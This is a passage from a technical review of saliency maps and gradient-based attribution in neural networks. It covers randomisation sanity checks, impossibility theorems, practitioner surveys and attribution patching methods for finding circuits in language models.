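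- **Weight randomisation.** Replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compare the map with the original after each step.
- **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the labels in the training data, train a new network until it fits more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

A map that explains the network should change substantially in both tests. These are the results for weight randomisation:

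| Method | How it works | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero during the backward pass | Map stays almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and Guided Backprop | Map stays almost the same |
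| Gradient×input and integrated gradients | Gradient, or average gradient, multiplied by the input | Outline of the object remains, but the signs no longer match |

A simple case shows why the gradient passes. If the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so random weights give a random map. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the input visible in the map again. In a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, every background pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit's outline stays visible however the network changes. Adebayo and his co-authors warn that an analyst who judged maps by eye could accept those from a network trained on shuffled labels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modified gradient×input that responds much more strongly to random weights.

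Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures may explain why methods fail the tests. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method works.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore created tasks where a trained and an untrained network should rely on different parts of the image. One task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task and both halves of the image for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other and may be too weak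 to separate methods in general. Their result shows that Guided Backprop depends on the model in some tasks. On ordinary photographs, however, a user still couldn't tell from its map whether the network had learned anything.

Another criticism weakens the plain gradient's pass. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with an index called SSIM, which contains this factor:

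$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical maps and about 0.005 for unrelated ones. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that produced random noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. The gradient may therefore have done well on the test partly because it is noisy.

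Binder and his co-authors also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should score low both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. These arguments are weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed even then.

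The evidence for text is thinner. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier. The integrated gradients scores after randomisation typically had about zero similarity to the originals, whether or not the average gradient was multiplied by the input. On images, the version with the multiplication had kept the picture's outline. They attribute the difference to summing values across a token's embedding in text, where positive and negative values cancel and there is no visible outline to preserve.

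This suggests the gradient norm would pass too, since it doesn't multiply by the embedding. But this isn't a direct test of the norm, because the norm discards signs, and the signs changed most in the image maps for gradient×input and integrated gradients.

Researchers now tend to treat the randomisation tests as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for a user's task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still reports the weight test but treats it as a complementary check because of Binder's criticisms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a version that averages the results over noisy copies of the input.

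### Irrelevant changes can alter the map

Suppose a network reads pictures whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A developer could store the same pictures on a scale from −1 to 0 and adjust the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks would then make the same prediction for every picture. For one neuron with one input, the numbers might be:

| Version | Input | Weight | Constant | Neuron's value | Gradient | Gradient×input |
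|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted scale | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, argue that a saliency method should react to a transformation of the input only if the model does, a requirement they call input invariance. They tested it on two handwritten-digit networks, both 98.3% accurate, whose inputs differed by a transformation that didn't affect their outputs. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient×input gave different ones.

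The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. An all-zero baseline gave different maps, because zero means black on one scale and white on the other. A baseline set to the darkest value in the data gave identical maps, because it moved with the scale. But Kindermans and colleagues made that baseline fail too, by adding a chequered pattern to every picture instead of the same number to every pixel. The network compensated for the pattern, so its predictions didn't change, but the pattern appeared in the map. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in a digit's gradient×input map.

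Normalising the data before training avoids the problem for some methods, but Kindermans and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee reliable maps under every transformation.

The token gradient norm is immune to this objection. Adding a constant vector to every embedding, with a matching correction in the first layer, leaves every gradient unchanged. However, the norm isn't invariant to stretching. Suppose two tokens have two-number gradients, and a developer doubles the first number of every embedding and halves the weights that read it. The model's predictions stay the same, but the first number of each gradient halves:

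| Token | Gradient before | Norm before | Gradient after | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Q | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |

The two tokens swap places in the ranking. An uneven stretch of the embeddings therefore changes the norm but a shift does not, and the reverse is true of gradient×input. No one stretches a finished model's embeddings before computing a map, but the example shows that the norm partly depends on how a model happens to store its embeddings, which has no effect on its behaviour.

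Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that BERT-based text models can be altered to have misleading gradients while their predictions barely change. This affects gradient×input maps and rankings by gradient norm. Integrated gradients were the most resilient of the maps tested. The problem matters most when an outside auditor examines a model whose developer has something to hide. It doesn't imply that gradients are misleading in models no one has tampered with.

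### Impossibility theorems

The main theoretical argument for integrated gradients is completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property can make scores useless for some common purposes.

They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature of an input changed somewhat. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher or lower value of some figure would help. A hospital may ask whether a model reacts at all to a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem applies under four conditions:

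- The scores are complete.
- The scores are linear. If the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of change that the person is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class. The class must include models with any chosen behaviour near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

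No test based only on the scores can reliably distinguish two behaviours of a model near the input, such as a rising and a falling output. If a test correctly identifies falling models 80% of the time, then in the worst case it identifies rising models at most 20% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the scores and guessing "falling" 80% of the time. This result applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley's averaging over the order in which inputs are added.

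Two models with a single feature, *x*, show why. The input is *x* = 1 and the baseline is *x* = 0. Model A outputs *x*. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 1 at *x* = 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Gradient at 1 | Gradient norm at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

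Completeness requires each model's score to equal the difference between its outputs at 1 and at 0, which is 1 for both models. The scores are therefore the same, even though raising the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a published analysis of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

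The theorem is a worst-case result, and trained networks may not behave like models designed to defeat the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and experiments. They prove that for a simple family of curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. To find the correct answers, they moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

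The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. In their experiments, gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. They say the gradient can clearly fail for questions about even moderately large changes.

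The guarantee is therefore of limited use for text, where replacing a word is usually a large step. In the table above, the gradient's main advantage is that its sign distinguishes model A from model B. The norm discards the sign, so it is 1 for both models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. For the watermark question with a single feature, a test that tries *n* random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

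$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest change to the feature, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect on the output that counts, and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. If $L$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, five runs detect a real effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and detecting the effect of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time would take roughly 20,000 runs, which is why people still want a score that takes little compute. But a narrow question about a prompt, such as whether the answer changes when one name replaces another, takes only a few runs.

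### Methods disagree, and so do the tests

A developer who computes several maps for one prediction often gets several answers, as with "eastwood" in the film-review sentence. Practitioners don't seem to have a settled way of choosing between them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Their reasons for choosing a method were mainly practical:

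| Reason for choosing a method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |

Respondents could give more than one reason. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the variety may reflect real differences between tasks.

Testing doesn't settle which method to use, because the tests also disagree. Binder and colleagues scored image maps by blurring patches and checking whether those with high scores affected the prediction most. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. But Guided Backprop had failed the weight randomisation test, which the gradient passed. Tests on text disagree too. Those that plant shortcuts in BERT favour the gradient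 norm, while those that remove words from LLaMA 2's input favour gradient×input.

Some of the disagreement between methods is harmless, because the gradient norm measures sensitivity while methods such as gradient×input measure contribution. But most users want to know which words led to the answer. Integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation are all meant to identify those words, and there is no accepted standard for choosing between them when their results differ.

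The gradient norm has fewer settings than most methods because it needs no baseline, number of steps or propagation rules. The choice of target and type of norm can still change how it ranks tokens. Having few settings makes its results easier to reproduce but does not ensure that they are correct.

### Maps have rarely helped people find unknown faults

A main reason to compute a saliency map is to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and developers usually don't know in advance what that is. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested image models trained to rely on planted artefacts. They found that saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing an artefact that the user didn't already know about. Kim and colleagues (2022) also found significant limitations in existing saliency methods, using synthetic images for which they knew the correct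 explanation.

Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 saliency methods on image networks with trojans, which are planted weaknesses that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. They compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the pattern and 0 elsewhere, and averaged the differences. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but all except one, a simple method from 2013, almost always did worse than a blank map.

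A blank map can have a lower average error than a map that clearly shows the trojan. Suppose the trojan covers 5% of the image. A blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that gives the trojan a perfect score of 1 and every other pixel 0.1 has an error of 0.095, although anyone looking at it would see the trojan immediately. Casper makes a similar point, and also notes that a map could beat the blank one by highlighting a single pixel of the trojan. The comparison therefore shows that the maps gave scores to pixels outside the trojan, but not that a person would have missed the trojan.

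Casper also criticises how the field evaluates its work. He says some researchers declare their maps better than the alternatives from looking at them, while others report numbers that have no direct bearing on an engineer's task. He knew of no paper that compared saliency maps with examining how a model handles a set of test examples, which might reveal the same faults. He also argues that a map covers only one input, so it is little help in predicting what the model would do with very different inputs.

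He does give one example of success with text. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed people the scores of individual tokens to help them rewrite passages until a language classifier made a mistake. This worked, but it took a lot of human effort and found only mistakes on passages close to the original. It is better evidence of usefulness than a heatmap that looks right, because a classifier's mistake can be checked without trusting the map.

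Other researchers have done little to fill the gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where the researchers say user studies are more common.

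People who use explanation methods are more positive. In the survey of 34 practitioners, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. But 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. A convincing but wrong explanation would probably also feel helpful, so these reports are weak evidence that the methods found real faults. The survey covered explanation methods of every kind, so we can't tell from it how useful saliency maps were.

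None of these studies tested whether the gradient norm of tokens helps people find faults in a language model. It may help with simple faults. If a classifier relies on "3 out of 10" and the map highlights those words, a developer can see the problem from the map alone. It seems less likely to help with faults that involve many words, or the absence of a word, because a map can only highlight tokens that are in the text.

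### A map shows where, but not how

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map, which gives its highest scores to exactly the words the model relied on, would leave out what the model did with them. For example, the gradient norm found both tokens of the planted ordered pair, "#0" and "#1", in BERT almost every time. A developer looking at the map would know that the two tokens mattered but not that their order did. If someone swapped the tokens, the label would change, but the map would still highlight both.

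This objection applies to the gradient norm and to every other method that gives each token a single score, because such scores can't represent a rule about how tokens combine. Someone could recover the rule by running the model on variations of the text, such as the same text with the tokens swapped. The map helps modestly with this by indicating which tokens to vary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general form of this problem. Methods that study only a model's inputs and outputs can't identify a unique explanation, because several explanations fit the same behaviour equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. The paper compares this with cognitive science, where similar difficulties encouraged researchers to study the brain directly with imaging. Interpretability researchers have similarly moved from studying the input to studying the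 model's internal parts.

According to the paper, looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem. Its title refers to an experiment from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper gives similar examples from language models:

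| Method | What it does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read information from a model's activations | Can do better than chance on a network with random weights |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into features that a person can interpret | Finds interpretable-looking features in untrained transformers |
| Circuit discovery | Looks for a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour | Can find many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks |

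In the paper's demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentences at the usual significance level. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove that result, so the paper treats it as the easy case. Non-identifiability is harder to fix, because collecting more data doesn't help if two explanations fit all of it.

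The problem with saliency maps and probes is mostly that they have too few constraints, so many explanations fit. Methods that intervene on a model's components have a different problem, because several routes through a network may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. If a researcher switches off one route, another may take over, making the first look unimportant.

The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated question, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a random network. This comparison is close to Adebayo's weight randomisation test, extended to other methods. The criticisms of that test would apply to it too, since an untrained network can respond sensibly to some inputs. The paper partly allows for this by suggesting several comparisons, including networks with only some layers randomised and networks saved partway through training.

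Moshkovitz and colleagues instead blame researchers for developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. Only 11% of the papers they analysed formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They want work on definitions, evaluation and practical use to take priority over new methods, though they don't propose pausing method development. Their criticism covers methods that claim to help users, including sparse autoencoders, but not research that studies a model's internals to understand it scientifically.

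Critics argue that trial and error may only add to the confusion in explanation research, because the field has no clear measure of progress. Deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, but each new method either predicted better on a shared benchmark or didn't. The argument is persuasive for saliency maps of natural text, where no one knows the correct map. It is less persuasive where researchers have planted a rule and checked that the model follows it, because they can then measure whether a method is right.

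## Attribution patching: the same gradients applied to a model's internal parts

To learn what a model does with the words it reads, researchers score the model's components instead of the words. These components include attention heads, neurons and the features that sparse autoencoders extract from the model's activations. The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The most direct way to test a component is to change its activation, the numbers it computes for a given text, and see whether the output changes. Testing every component this way takes far too many runs in a large model, so researchers estimate the results from gradients.

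### Activation patching and its cost

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a pair from a much-studied task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something:

| Prompt | Text | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to | Mary |
| Corrupted | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to | John |

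The target is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", so it is high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.
3. Record how far the target has moved towards its clean value.

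If patching one activation moves the target most of the way, that activation was enough to carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Nanda applies this to GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. In the early layers, patching has this effect at the position of the second "John". In layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word without passing through the words in between. The test doesn't show how the model knows that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name.

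Results from one pair of prompts are also noisy. GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias towards "John" that accounts for about 1 of a total logit difference of about 3. Nanda removes this bias by swapping the roles of the two prompts and averaging the results.

Patching can also overwrite a clean activation with a corrupted one. This tests whether the model needs the clean activation, not whether that activation is enough by itself. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) patch this way in *AtP*. They treat the older practice of setting an activation to zero as a special case in which the replacement doesn't come from a prompt.

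Each patch requires its own forward pass, and a component has to be tested separately at each token position because its activation differs from one position to the next. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

### Deriving the estimate

Attribution patching comes from a project that Nanda worked on at Anthropic. It treats each patch as a small change and assumes that the model responds to small changes in a straight line. Let $T(a)$ be the target as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the clean run held as it was. Close to the clean value,

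$$T(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx T(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

Rearranging gives an estimate of how far the target would fall if the corrupted activation replaced the clean one:

$$A = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}} \approx T(a_{\text{clean}}) - T(a_{\text{corr}})$$

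A positive score means the clean activation favours the clean answer. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass from the target gives the gradient for every component. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or about 30,000 times fewer.

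In Nanda's version, the clean activation replaces the corrupted one, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The formula above takes it from the clean run, as do Kramár and colleagues. Where the target curves, the two choices give different answers. Suppose the target is $\sqrt{a}$, with a corrupted activation of 1 and a clean activation of 4. The true change is $\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{1} = 1$, and the two activations are 3 apart:

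| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted point, *a* = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Clean point, *a* = 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of *a* = 1.75 and *a* = 3.25 | 0.328 | 0.98 |

The two points in the last row are the midpoints of the two halves of the path from 1 to 4. Averaging the gradients at these points almost removes the error but requires a second backward pass.

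Scores for parts of the same layer can be added, so the score for a layer of heads is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't, because a later head's activation partly depends on the earlier head's, and the sum would count their shared effect twice.

Nanda presents the method as a way to find candidates to check with real patches. It approximated those patches decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch replaces nearly all the model's information at that position.

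### How it relates to scores for tokens

The embedding of a token is an activation too, so the formula applies to it unchanged. If the corrupted input is a vector of zeros and the gradient comes from the real input, the score for token *i* is

$$(x_i - 0) \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i$$

This is gradient×input. If the gradient is averaged along the path from the corrupted input to the real one, the score is integrated gradients with the corrupted input as the baseline. Edin and colleagues write all the scores they compare as $(x - \tilde{x}) \cdot \alpha$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the replacement and $\alpha$ is the gradient or a method's substitute for it. The replacement is the embedding of a blank space when they score tokens, and the layer's average activation when they score components.

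The replacement can also be a real word. The embedding of "Mary" minus the embedding of "John", multiplied by the gradient at the second "John", estimates the effect of replacing that "John" with "Mary". This is easier to interpret than replacement with a zero vector, since no word has a zero embedding, but swapping a whole word is still a large change for a linear estimate.

The L2 norm of the gradient isn't a case of this formula, because it names no replacement and has no sign. Three invented heads show how far apart the two scores can be:

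| Head | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient | Gradient norm | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 3) | (0.5, 1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | −0.3 |
| C | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |

Head C has by far the largest gradient norm because a small change in its activation would change the target a lot. But its activation is the same on both prompts, so it can't explain why the answers differ. An attribution patching score can't exceed the gradient norm times the distance between the two activations. This limit is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 for head A, close to its actual score, and zero for head C.

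Kramár and colleagues point out that before interpretability researchers adopted the formula, others had used similar ones since 2016 to decide which parts of a network they could delete to make it smaller.

### From components to connections

An attention head reads from the residual stream, so a researcher can ask how much one particular head depends on one particular earlier head. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score these connections, which they call edges. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

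$$A_{u \to v} = (a_u^{\text{clean}} - a_u^{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

The first factor is the change in *u*'s output, and the second is how sensitive the target is to *v*'s input. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores. Even GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has on the order of 10,000 edges (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Patching*), so testing each with its own forward pass is slow.

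Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, a slower method that goes through the edges using activation patching and removes those with little effect. They used three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand, and treated those circuits as the correct answers. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuits' edges above all the others, across every possible cut-off. Edge attribution patching had the best score on two of the tasks and ACDC on the third.

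They then compared the gradient scores with real activation patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as attribution patching overestimating effects by about a factor of two. The slope alone is weak evidence for this, because an R² of 0.27 is a correlation of about 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would produce a slope of about 0.52 from scatter alone. They have better evidence for particular edges. For the outliers they traced, the target rose steeply at first and then flattened out as they moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value, so the initial slope overstated the total change, as it does for $\sqrt{a}$ starting from *a* = 1.

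Inaccurate scores can still find the circuit because the important edges only need to rank near the top. On the task with John and Mary, only six edges from outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The known circuits are also an imperfect standard, since people found them by hand and may have missed parts. ACDC was still useful as a second step on the documentation task, where running it on the edges the gradient method had kept gave better results than the gradient method alone.

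Researchers sometimes measure the damage from a patch by the KL divergence between the new output probabilities and the original ones, but using this target in attribution patching makes every score zero. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the clean run, where its gradient is zero for every component. Syed and colleagues instead used logit differences or similar task-specific targets.

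Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov dealt with flat spots of this kind in 2024 by bringing in integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the gradient at the clean run with an average over *m* points:

$$A_{u \to v} = (a_u^{\text{clean}} - a_u^{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\right|_{x^{(k)}}, \qquad x^{(k)} = x^{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}\,(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corr}})$$

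At each of *m* points, the program blends the embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on the blend and collects the gradients for all edges in one backward pass. It therefore needs *m* forward and *m* backward passes, however many edges there are. The last point is the clean prompt, so the average is weighted towards the clean end. With two steps on the square-root example, it would give 0.85, closer to 1 than 0.75 but not as close as the result from the two midpoints.

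This version also works with the KL divergence because most of the path isn't flat, so researchers can use it to study questions with several acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the divergence penalizes every shift in probability equally. It therefore doesn't separate edges that raise the correct answer's probability from edges that lower it, and it can miss components that work against the answer.

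### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter a great deal but get a low score from attribution patching. They worry more about these than about unimportant components with high scores, because their procedure catches the second kind of error. It checks the highest-scoring components with real activation patching, but it doesn't check the lowest-scoring ones.

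One cause of such misses is the softmax function in attention. Each score that goes into it compares one position's query vector with another position's key vector. When one position already has almost all the weight, changing its score slightly has hardly any effect. Suppose its score is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, with a single competing position whose score stays at 0:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Change |
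|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 8 | −2 | −10 |
| Attention weight | 0.9997 | 0.119 | −0.88 |
| Change predicted from the clean gradient | | | −0.003 |

Patching that key removes most of the weight, but the gradient predicts a change about 260 times too small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the part of the model that comes after them. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In a 12-billion-parameter model, many of the missed components were queries and keys with large changes in attention weights, as this explanation predicts.

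The other cause is cancellation. A head can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and when the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in one can be a large error relative to their sum. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is +0.10. If the straight-line estimate gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

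The repair, called GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer of the model and blocks the gradient through that layer. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| A^{(\ell)} \right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $A^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. Suppose that in a 12-layer model, the whole indirect effect in the example passes through layer 7. The estimate is then 1.00 with layer 7 blocked, 0 with the head's own layer blocked, and 0.01 with any of the other ten blocked. The combined score is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10, so the head no longer falls to the bottom of the ranking. The score equals the true total only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

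The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Of the three most badly missed neurons that GradDrop recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. This points to strong cancellation in those two neurons. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled, though two indirect effects could have.

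With both repairs, the method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and check the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching whole blocks and then searching the blocks that mattered. AtP\* did better still at finding every important component for a single pair of prompts. When they averaged over many pairs, GradDrop helped less, because the cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts.

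Most of their prompt pairs were closely matched, such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China". The methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text. The tests cover rankings, so they don't show whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate, and the models came from one family. Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for users who can't test every component. It patches random subsets of the lower-ranked components and calculates an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large a missed effect could be.

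### When activation patching itself misses a component

The fixes in AtP\* bring gradient estimates closer to the results of activation patching, on the assumption that those results are correct. Edin and colleagues dispute that assumption, because both methods underestimate the importance of attention to information that the model holds in two places.

Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

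- It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly before the program takes the gradient.
- It treats the scale used in layer normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, as AttnLRP does.

The temperature change is the new part. Suppose three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, where the first two hold the same useful information and the third holds none. The gradient for the first score is about 0.0017, because raising it mostly takes weight from the identical second position. At a temperature of 2, the third position gets more of the weight, so the gradient is more than five times as large.

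Edin and colleagues defend the larger score with an example from Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, both are responsible, even though he would still have died if only one had fired. Edin and colleagues exclude components that act only after something else has failed, because those did not contribute to the original output.

By this argument, a high score can be correct even for a component whose patch has no effect, though Kramár and colleagues would count it as a false positive. The better standard depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete one head needs to know the effect of removing it alone, but a search for where the model holds a fact needs to find both copies.

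In their tests on Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, GIM picked out components better than attribution patching, AtP\* and integrated gradients in the early layers, and integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. They had implemented only the softmax repair from AtP\*. GIM also scores tokens, and there the gains over older methods are larger. This is the average fall in the output as they replaced the top tokens with spaces, for Llama 3.1 8B on a task of checking claims against evidence:

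| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 |
| GIM | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement over gradient×input came from the two changes that GIM shares with earlier methods. Adding the temperature change helped most models but sometimes worsened the scores for the smaller of the two Qwen models, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'. Edin and colleagues couldn't show that the temperature change works by correcting for duplicate information, since it also alters the backward pass in other ways.

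### Holding parts of the model constant

Layer normalisation can make the gradient misleading because it divides a vector by a measure of its size. Suppose a simplified version divides a vector by its length, and the target is the second number of the result. If the clean vector is (0, 10) and the corrupted one is (10, 0), the target is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. The gradient at the clean vector is (0, 0), because lengthening the vector doesn't change the result, and tilting it slightly has no first-order effect when the second number is already at its maximum. Attribution patching therefore gives a score of 0, although the target changes by 1 between the two runs.

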